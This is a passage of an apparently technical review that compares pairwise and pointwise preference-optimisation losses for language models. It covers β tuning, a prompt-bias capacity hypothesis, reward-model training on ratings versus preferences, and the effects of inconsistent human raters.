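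Luck in tuning doesn't explain the pairwise methods' lead at 8B. The pointwise methods had more chances to find a good setting, with 112 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate in the study's listed grids, compared with 67 for the pairwise methods. Averaged over its three best settings, each pairwise method still scores at least 25.7%, and each pointwise method at most 22.8%. However, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, and NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO at the lowest, so a wider range might have changed the gap in either direction.

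In mathematics, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlap with the 7B model but not with the 14B model, where the pairwise methods score 1.5 points higher on average. The gap comes mostly from harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Cal-DPO had the highest score of the eight methods with the 14B model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the pairwise methods all scored above 54% and the pointwise methods all scored below 52%.

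These results also help explain NCA's large lead over DPO in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who trained on data from the same collection. Here, all the models first learned from correct solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and DPO beat NCA at both sizes. Part of NCA's earlier lead with the 7B model probably came from teaching it to imitate correct solutions, which it had not yet been trained to do.

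### Pairs of losses with the same score

Comparing the average results of pairwise and pointwise losses doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise training, because the losses also differ in shape and in how they treat length. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner comparison because they use the same score and differ only in whether the loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. With the 8B model, ORPO, which does subtract, scores 7.4 points higher than ASFT.

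The study adds two more such comparisons in mathematics, using scores from other methods. With the AlphaPO score, the pairwise loss is ahead by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 points at 14B. With a score based on the inverse ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, it is ahead by 0.3 points at 7B and 0.9 points at 14B.

These comparisons are less fair to the pointwise losses than they look, because all three scores have a badly placed zero point, which affects pointwise losses but not pairwise ones. AlphaPO's score, at the settings that worked best, and the inverse-ratio score are negative for every response. Their sigmoid is therefore always below one half, so even a winning response can never be rated more likely good than bad. The log-odds are zero when the typical token probability is one half, a threshold unrelated to quality.

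The log-ratio score has a more meaningful zero point, since it is zero when the policy is unchanged from the reference. The three pointwise methods that use it trail the pairwise average by about 4.5 points with the 8B model, while ASFT trails by 6.9. In tests by Jung and colleagues, plain cross-entropy on the log-ratio score also trailed DPO, and shifting the zero point helped.

### The effect of tuning β

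ASFT's 87.2% on summaries depended on tuning $\beta$. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, as in the original method, it would have scored 43.8%, which is 43.4 points lower. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's score by only 7.0 points. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, tuning added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

The algebra shows what goes wrong at $\beta = 1$. Since $\sigma(o) = p$, the ASFT loss becomes

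$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, and its gradient with respect to $\log p_w$ never shrinks. The second term shrinks as the loser becomes less probable, so the method turns into imitation of the winner. With a small $\beta$, both sigmoids stay near one half, and the loss pushes the winner's log-odds up and the loser's down with nearly equal force.

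ORPO also behaves this way at a small $\beta$, as do the log-ratio methods. When the scores are close to zero, APO-Zero, NCA and DPO all reduce to a constant minus a multiple of $s_w - s_l$, so a very small $\beta$ makes a pointwise loss behave much like a pairwise one. On summaries, the best values of $\beta$ were 0.05 for DPO, 0.001 for APO-Zero, 0.0001 for NCA and 0.00003 for Cal-DPO. The methods may therefore have tied on this task partly because tuning had removed most of the difference between the two kinds of loss.

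DPO's best value here is the one LiPO used for all seven losses. If losses on win rates behave similarly, that choice suited DPO but hurt point-sigmoid.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested DPO on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and on three Llama models. Even for this one method, the best hyperparameters did not transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets.

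### The average score for a prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the results to how each loss affects the prompt bias, their term for the average score of a prompt's responses.

1. Training can change the scores for a prompt in two ways. It can change the gaps between responses, which affects their order, or move all the scores together, which changes only the average.
2. The sum of a loss's gradients over a prompt's responses, which is always zero for a pairwise loss, measures its incentive to move the average.
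3. For a pointwise loss the sum is generally not zero. With ASFT it is proportional to $\sigma(\beta o_w) + \sigma(\beta o_l) - 1$, which vanishes only if the two scores are exactly opposite.
4. A model has limited capacity. Whatever it spends on moving the averages is not available for pairs that it still ranks wrongly.

The first three steps follow from the formulas and are another way of describing the level term. The fourth is a hypothesis. If it holds, pointwise losses should do worse than pairwise losses only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough spare capacity for both kinds of loss to do well. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to shift the averages much, so neither kind has an advantage. On this reading, summaries were easy, chat was too hard for the 3B model, and chat was of intermediate difficulty for the 8B model.

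This fits the table, but the study has no separate measure of difficulty. It infers which tasks are easy or hard largely from the results that the hypothesis is meant to explain.

### Tests of the explanation

The most direct test is a toy experiment. Each prompt is a random number between 0 and 1, and each of its two responses is a number representing quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues centred the two qualities on zero, then added 0.9 to both whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The response with the higher number counted as the preferred one. A small network with one hidden layer produced a score from the prompt and one response's number. The researchers trained it with each loss, using one to eight hidden units and 1,000 random seeds.

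Without the added 0.9, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With it, the losses' accuracies overlapped for the smallest network, the pairwise losses reached clearly higher accuracy with three hidden units, and the gap closed with more than four.

They also measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts, using an intraclass correlation. For two responses per prompt it is

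$$\text{ICC} = 2\,\frac{\text{variance of the prompts' average scores}}{\text{variance of all the scores}} - 1$$

If two prompts each have scores of 1 and −1, their averages are equal and the ICC is −1. If one prompt has scores of 3 and 1 and the other has −1 and −3, the variance of the prompt averages is 4, the variance of all the scores is 5, and the ICC is 0.6. In the toy experiment with the added 0.9, the ICC fell further under pointwise losses than under pairwise ones, as predicted.

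Pointwise losses remove differences between prompts, and removing them reduced accuracy in this experiment. But the toy task differs from language-model training in two important ways. A network can rank every pair correctly by copying the response's number, which takes only one hidden unit. Even the smallest network therefore had enough capacity for the ranking itself, whereas the explanation requires a hard task to leave the network short of it. The prompt bias was also present in the input from the start, but APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO start with no bias to remove, because a log-ratio score is zero for every response before training. Only ASFT starts with average scores that differ between prompts, which may be one reason it did worst.

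On the real models, pairwise methods had a higher ICC on chat with the 8B model, but the results were mixed in the other two Llama experiments. The result for summaries doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because if the task was easy enough for pointwise methods to shift the averages and still rank well, their ICC should have been clearly lower there too. Another possible reason for the mixed result is that, with such tiny values of $\beta$, the losses hardly controlled the average.

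The same concern applies to the 8B model. Suppose a pair has reached log-ratios of −100 for the winner and −200 for the loser. At the best settings, the summed gradient would be about 7% of the average gradient magnitude on each response for NCA and APO-Zero, and 19% for Cal-DPO. That seems too small to explain a gap of more than four points, unless the log-ratios were much larger in magnitude.

The losses also differ in which pairs they continue to train on, and this may matter as much. DPO's gradient becomes very small once the gap between the two scores is large enough, whatever their level. A pointwise loss keeps raising the winner's score until that score is high, even if the pair is already in the right order. Gorbatovski and colleagues also mention this difference, and it doesn't depend on capacity. An experiment could test its effect by keeping the level term and reducing the weight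 of pairs the model already ranks correctly.

In another experiment, they varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before preference training of the 8B model. Pairwise methods were generally ahead once the model had seen more than 5% of UltraChat, but at 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO, an exception the hypothesis doesn't explain.

### From binary pairs to win rates

Each pair has a winner labelled 1 and a loser labelled 0, so the labels for every prompt average one half, as win rates do. The findings about the level should therefore also apply to point-sigmoid and to squared error with one half subtracted.

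Cal-DPO is similar to one of the runs missing from LiPO, which would have used squared error on centred labels. Cal-DPO matched DPO on TL;DR, whereas point-mse came far behind in LiPO. The models, judges and labels all differ, but a squared-error loss can do well on this task when its targets are centred and its $\beta$ is tuned. None of the four pointwise methods fits every response to a positive target, so the study provides no direct evidence on plain point-mse.

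The effect of label size is untested, since binary labels treat a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. Fractional labels could help by keeping the model from fitting noise in near-ties, or they could hurt, as they seem to have done with the softmax loss in LiPO.

### Why QRPO did better

In the experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, a pointwise loss matched or beat DPO on length-corrected chat scores and on code, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. That is the size at which pointwise methods lost here. The two studies differ in several ways:

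| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Matrenok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Whether the response beat the other one in its pair | The share of reference samples that it matched or beat |
| A pair of excellent responses | One is labelled a loser | Both can have labels near 1 |
| Constant in the target | Fixed by each method, regardless of $Z(x)$ | The exact $\beta\log Z(x)$ for the quantile reward |
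| Information available to DPO | The same as for the pointwise methods | Less, since DPO saw only which response won |
| Training responses | Those in UltraFeedback | Those in the dataset or new samples, whichever worked better |
| Starting models | Base models after fine-tuning on UltraChat | Models with more extensive instruction training |

The difference between QRPO's graded rewards and the other study's binary labels can't fully explain the two studies' different results. On the Magpie-Air dataset, Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference sample per prompt, so every QRPO label was 0 or 1, and QRPO still beat DPO with Llama.

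The comparison behind those labels probably matters more. A label of 1 meant the response was at least as good as a sample from the starting model. Magpie-Air's responses come from a stronger model, so often both responses in a pair should have become more likely. DPO has to make one of them less likely, and so would a pointwise loss whose labels come from the pair. Matrenok and colleagues make this argument themselves and describe the two updates as conflicting.

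If this is right, a pointwise loss helps when the label contains information about the level and hurts when it doesn't. Win rates within a list always average one half, so they contain no information about the level. Win rates against separate samples from the reference policy would contain that information.

The data probably mattered as well. On UltraFeedback, where QRPO used three reference samples, most of the compared methods did best when samples from the starting model replaced the dataset's responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the original responses. Separating these explanations would require training on quantile labels and on win-or-lose labels in a single pipeline, each with and without the level term, and neither study ran this experiment.

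### A comparison at one β

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five random seeds for each. The 19 others included KTO, Cal-DPO, SPPO and a form of APO. On GSM8K, none of them did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse.

The losses may still differ. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not statistically significant after correction for 19 comparisons. Every method also used $\beta = 0.1$, hundreds of times the value that worked well for Cal-DPO in the chat experiments, so some of the losses may have performed far below their best.

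The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. KTO scored slightly higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% against 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (80.2% against 83.9%). SimPO went from last to first. KTO's decline relative to DPO resembles the pattern that Gorbatovski and colleagues found, but the evidence comes from a single method on one task. On a harder mathematics benchmark, five training methods that had differed by 19 points on GSM8K scored within 0.6 points of each other.

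### Online training

All these experiments used fixed pairs for training, and Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their explanation to that case. A wrong constant does less harm when the responses come from the policy being trained, as in SPPO, so pointwise losses should be at less of a disadvantage there.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, provide a comparison. Their method, A*-PO, first samples eight answers per problem from the reference policy and uses them to estimate $\beta\log Z(x)$. It then trains on one new answer per problem at a time, with the loss

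$$\big(s(x,y) - (r(x,y) - \hat V(x))\big)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat V(x)$ is the estimate. They compared it with REBEL, which fits the difference between two new answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and training time for Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | A*-PO | REBEL | Hours, A*-PO | Hours, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.8% | 57.8% | 6.9 | 10.3 |
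| 3B | 66.2% | 67.0% | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| 7B | 76.2% | 74.6% | 11.0 | 14.7 |

With 500 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about two points, so the two methods are tied. A*-PO used less memory because it processes one answer per problem instead of two, and its policy stayed closer to the reference. (REBEL measures its log-ratios against the previous round's policy, so the loss isn't the only difference.)

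Brantley and colleagues calculate the constant in A*-PO with $\beta = 0.5$ but train with $\beta = 0.001$, so the constant isn't exact for that training. If half of the reference answers to a problem are correct, their constant is about 0.72, while the exact one for $\beta = 0.001$ is 0.999. Correct answers therefore have a target of 0.28 instead of nearly 0, and wrong answers have a target of −0.72 instead of nearly −1. The method still works, which suggests that for online training the constant needs to be little more than a sensible baseline.

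*DeepVideo-R1* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, reports a similar result. It samples a group of answers and fits each answer's score by squared error to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This did better than fitting the raw reward with a sampled estimate of $Z(x)$. The paper attributes the difference to errors in that estimate and to the high variance of raw rewards. The choice of constant may explain only part of the difference, because dividing by the standard deviation also changes the scale of the targets.

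## The same losses on a separate reward model

Developers also use squared error and sigmoid cross-entropy to train reward models, with the model's output replacing the log-ratio score in the same formulas. This output doesn't come from a probability, so there is no $\beta$, no reference policy and no constraint on the scores, and the network can meet every target. For labels spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible policy at $\beta = 0.05$ had an expected squared error of 0.325 per response, compared with 0.083 for a reward model that always outputs 0.5.

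Reward models can therefore help separate two explanations of why pointwise losses did badly on policies. If the cause was unreachable targets, pointwise losses should do about as well as pairwise ones on reward models. If the cause was that fitting each prompt's average score uses up the network's capacity, as Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest, some of the gap should remain, because a reward model has to fit that average too.

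### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

The best-matched comparison comes from NVIDIA. Its HelpSteer2 dataset has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and annotators rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added labels for which of the two responses annotators thought was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Before then, comparing training on ratings with training on preferences required either using different data or deriving the preferences from the ratings, and deriving them worked poorly in the team's early experiments.

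They trained Llama 3.1 70B in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses with a known winner.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Squared error on ratings, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Squared error on ratings, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

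The first row is point-mse with ratings instead of win rates. The standard error is about half a point, so this loss ties with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss and is probably ahead of the plain one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't, because it ignores how strong each preference was.

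Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result, and extrapolating the weights in the direction of the second stage raised it to 94.1%. The two kinds of label overlap heavily, since the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings have a correlation of 0.90. But in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one, a distinction that can't be recorded on a five-point scale.

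### Winners and losers as separate examples

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested cross-entropy in the same role. They split each comparison into two training examples, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. They used the classifier's logit as the reward. This is point-sigmoid with binary labels and an unconstrained score.

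The method relies on the earlier point that many uses of a reward model need only to rank responses in the right order. A classifier that predicts how often a response wins can supply that order if all the responses face the same mix of opponents. Sun and colleagues also prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of a response's overall chance of winning is at least $r - C$, where $C$ is the logarithm of the opponents' average $e^{r}$. For the three responses with strengths of 2, 0 and −2 in the earlier example, $C$ is 1.04. The lower bounds are therefore 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04, while the actual logits are 1.31, 0 and −1.31. The bound is loose for weak responses and wouldn't establish the order by itself.

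The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs. Six language models generated responses to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, and an existing reward model served as the annotator, with an adjustable error rate. Small networks then learned rewards from numerical representations of the texts. For each test prompt, the response with the highest learned reward was selected from 500 candidates, and the annotator model scored it.

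The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model when 28% to 30% of the labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did better because a response's overall chance of winning is a simpler target than its chance against each opponent. Per-response cross-entropy may also help by pulling every score towards zero, which limits how far the network can go to fit a wrong label. All runs used the same hyperparameters, so tuning could change the result.

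Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, report a similar test with fully fine-tuned language models. They trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer2's preferences, using squared error to fit labels of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked 75.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% to 74.8% for squared error on ratings and for Bradley–Terry training. The 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked 65.0% correctly, compared with 68.6% with ratings. Binary labels therefore didn't reduce the larger model's accuracy, but the smaller model did worse with them, so the capacity explanation could still be right.

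### Six losses on one small network

In LiPO, squared error came last and LambdaLoss first. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* comes closest to repeating that comparison on a reward model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes 64 candidate texts for a particular user, such as headlines in that user's style. A 2.8-million-parameter network then scores each candidate from the larger model's internal representations. Only the loss changes between runs. The training labels are ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with what the user actually wrote on a scale from 0 to 1.

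The last column below averages the published results over nine datasets. Each result is the ROUGE-L of the candidate that the small network ranked first.

| Loss | LiPO policy, summary proxy win rate (%) | Small network, average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.43 | 0.2273 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.40 | 0.2258 |
| ListMLE | 88.27 | 0.2280 |
| Pairwise logistic, all pairs | 88.52 | 0.2277 |
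| LambdaLoss (LambdaRank for the small network) | 90.60 | 0.2249 |

The sixth loss, Bradley–Terry on sampled pairs, also averaged 0.2277. Squared error was behind it by at most 0.002 on eight datasets and ahead by 0.005 on the ninth. LambdaRank fell from first place to last.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* calls the losses comparable because their scores differ by at most 0.012 on any dataset. That is fair for most of the nine datasets, but not for news headlines, where a single random candidate scores about 0.144. Squared error scored 0.159, a gain of 0.015 over that baseline, while LambdaRank scored 0.148, a gain of only 0.004. Each loss had one training run, so the exact order means little.

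Before training, the researchers shifted and rescaled the labels to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 within each list of candidates. Every prompt therefore had the same average target, which a network with an unconstrained output can easily meet. Squared error did well under these conditions, as the unreachable-target explanation predicts. The paper also recommends pointwise training for its absolute scale, but this rescaling removes any absolute scale from the labels.

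### Where fitting differences still did better

To test their theory on real responses, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They then fitted linear functions of a language model's 3,072 internal features, minimizing squared error on either the rewards or the differences between them. With 512 labelled responses per training prompt, fitting differences rather than rewards reduced the reward lost from choosing the wrong response by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models. The advantage was statistically significant for all three with 64 or more responses per prompt.

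A linear function is probably too simple to reproduce how the average reward varies from prompt to prompt, so fitting that average distorts the ranking. The average can therefore cause problems even in a reward model, which, unlike a policy, has no probabilities that must sum to one. These problems are much smaller than in LiPO, though.

Process reward models, which judge each step of a solution, provide another case. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with per-step cross-entropy accepted 67.26% of wrong steps, while one trained with a pairwise loss accepted 61.75%. The paper attributes the difference to nearly correct steps, such as one that sets up most of a solution correctly but contains an arithmetic error. Cross-entropy pushes such a step's score towards 0, while the pairwise loss only requires it to score below a correct step. Both models still accepted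 most wrong steps, and the acceptance rate isn't a clean measure of ranking because lowering all scores would also reduce it.

### When the level matters

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt has no effect on some uses of a reward model and ruins others.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | The order within the prompt |
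| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The differences within the prompt, including their size |
| Adding several rewards for one prompt | The differences in each reward, on compatible scales |
| Multiplying rewards, or rejecting responses below a safety limit | The level of each reward |
| Keeping the best 30% of a dataset | The order across prompts |
| Keeping every response above a fixed score | The score itself |

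If a developer combines rewards only by adding them, a constant in either reward raises every total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how responses rank. If the developer multiplies them, a constant can change the ranking. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 and 2. The products are 3 and 2. Adding 5 to both helpfulness scores changes the products to 8 and 12, so the second response now ranks higher.

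Wang and colleagues give a good example of a reward whose level is useless for filtering and harmless in reinforcement learning. Their best model started out predicting ratings from 0 to 4, but after pairwise training and extrapolation its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.65. They recommend the version trained only on ratings for filtering data by an absolute threshold. They nevertheless used the best model in reinforcement learning with four responses per prompt, subtracting the average reward of the other three from each. This removes any constant. The trained policy won 57.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against about 41% for three versions of DPO trained on the same preferences. (The training was online as well, so the reward model doesn't deserve all the credit.)

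### Which labels supply a level

Win rates within a list can't measure the overall level of a prompt's responses, because they average one half for every prompt. In the earlier example, four excellent responses to one prompt and four useless ones to another got the same labels. A developer who used those labels to select the better half of the eight would keep two excellent responses and two useless ones. Selecting by the scores of a reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would give the same result.

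The same effect appears in the Qwen3 experiment with binary labels, which also average one half. Differences between prompts made up only 13% of the variation in the model's scores, the lowest share among the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained.

In HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with four rated responses to most prompts, about 26% of the variation in helpfulness lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to test the level directly. They split squared error into the error within each prompt and the error in the prompt's average, the same split that gives the level term for policies. They then trained three versions of each model, one with the correct averages, one with averages shuffled between prompts, and one with no averages. Each version scored the responses to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers compared the human ratings of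 the 30% it scored highest.

| Model | Gain in helpfulness from correct averages, over none | Over shuffled ones | Pairs ranked correctly, correct averages | Pairs ranked correctly, no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 0.122 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.118 | 0.111 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

The gains are in points on the 0 to 4 scale, and they appeared with all five random seeds. Learning the level improved selection across prompts but lowered accuracy within prompts by 0.8 percentage points. The capacity explanation predicts such a drop, but this one is only a small fraction of the size needed to explain LiPO.

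On HelpSteer2 the drop in accuracy disappeared. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked 68.1% of pairs correctly with the correct averages and 65.0% without them. This improvement is surprising because only about 2% of the variation in HelpSteer2's ratings is between prompts. However, the average of two ratings still indicates whether those two responses are good, and the network can apply what it learns from that to other prompts.

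A fixed rating scale therefore doesn't guarantee a useful level for each prompt. HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses together, so they may have rated each one relative to the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the two datasets also differ in their raters and response sources, so the cause is uncertain.

Pairwise training can also keep the level, although nothing in the loss preserves it. The same study took six released reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, which leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for a model trained on pairs, which lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Presumably a network that has learned from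 comparisons to give evasive or muddled answers lower scores does so on every prompt.

Such a level is still too unstable for a fixed threshold. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer's validation set kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Better selection also may not lead to a better policy. When the researchers trained one policy on data filtered with the subtraction and another on data filtered without it, neither was detectably better.

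A developer can use comparisons to learn a response's overall level of quality by pairing it with responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues compared random responses to different prompts, so a response to a badly answered prompt could lose to nearly every other response. This also improved the choice among 500 responses to a single prompt, mostly when the responses to each prompt were too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them. Their annotator was a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, so any two responses can be compared. Human annotators would find it much harder to compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a proof.

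### Inconsistent raters

The main objection to ratings is that people don't use a scale consistently. One rater gives a 3 where another gives a 4, and a rater may become stricter over weeks of work. A strict and a lenient rater can still agree on which of two responses is better, so comparisons seem more reliable.

The harm this does depends on whether the same person rates all the responses to a prompt. If so, that person's leniency adds the same amount to each rating. This is the arbitrary offset in the model of Lee and colleagues, and fitting differences removes it. If different people rate the responses, the offsets don't cancel. Leniency with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across raters then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points to the difference between two ratings.

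If prompts are assigned to raters at random, differences in leniency are only noise, which squared error averages out over many prompts. Leniency is more dangerous when raters specialise. For example, if a lenient rater scores all the code and a strict one scores all the essays, the reward model will learn to score code higher than essays, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

Using several raters for each response helps. If a single rater has reliability $\rho$, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that isn't the rater's own error, then the average of three independent raters has reliability

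$$\rho_3 = \frac{3\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.48 by one method, which gives 0.73 for the average of three. Other methods give 0.62 and 0.78 for one rater. Averaging doesn't help if all the raters drift together. A developer can detect this drift by periodically having them rate a fixed set of old responses again.

Comparisons are less consistent than the objection implies. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.489 for the raw preferences, but rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. The ratings had reached 0.791 in the earlier release. Much of the preferences' apparent reliability therefore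 comes from discarding difficult cases. In both the ratings and the preferences, annotators also favoured the second response they saw by about 5 percentage points.

A developer who only partly trusts the ratings can give the level term a weight between 0 and 1. In simulations, Lee and colleagues chose the weight by cross-validation. They measured the error on differences between responses to held-out prompts, because offsets would distort the error on the ratings themselves. This method suits a model that will choose between responses to one prompt. If the model will filter a dataset, it makes more sense to choose the weight with which it selects the best responses across prompts, as judged by raters who didn't label the training data.
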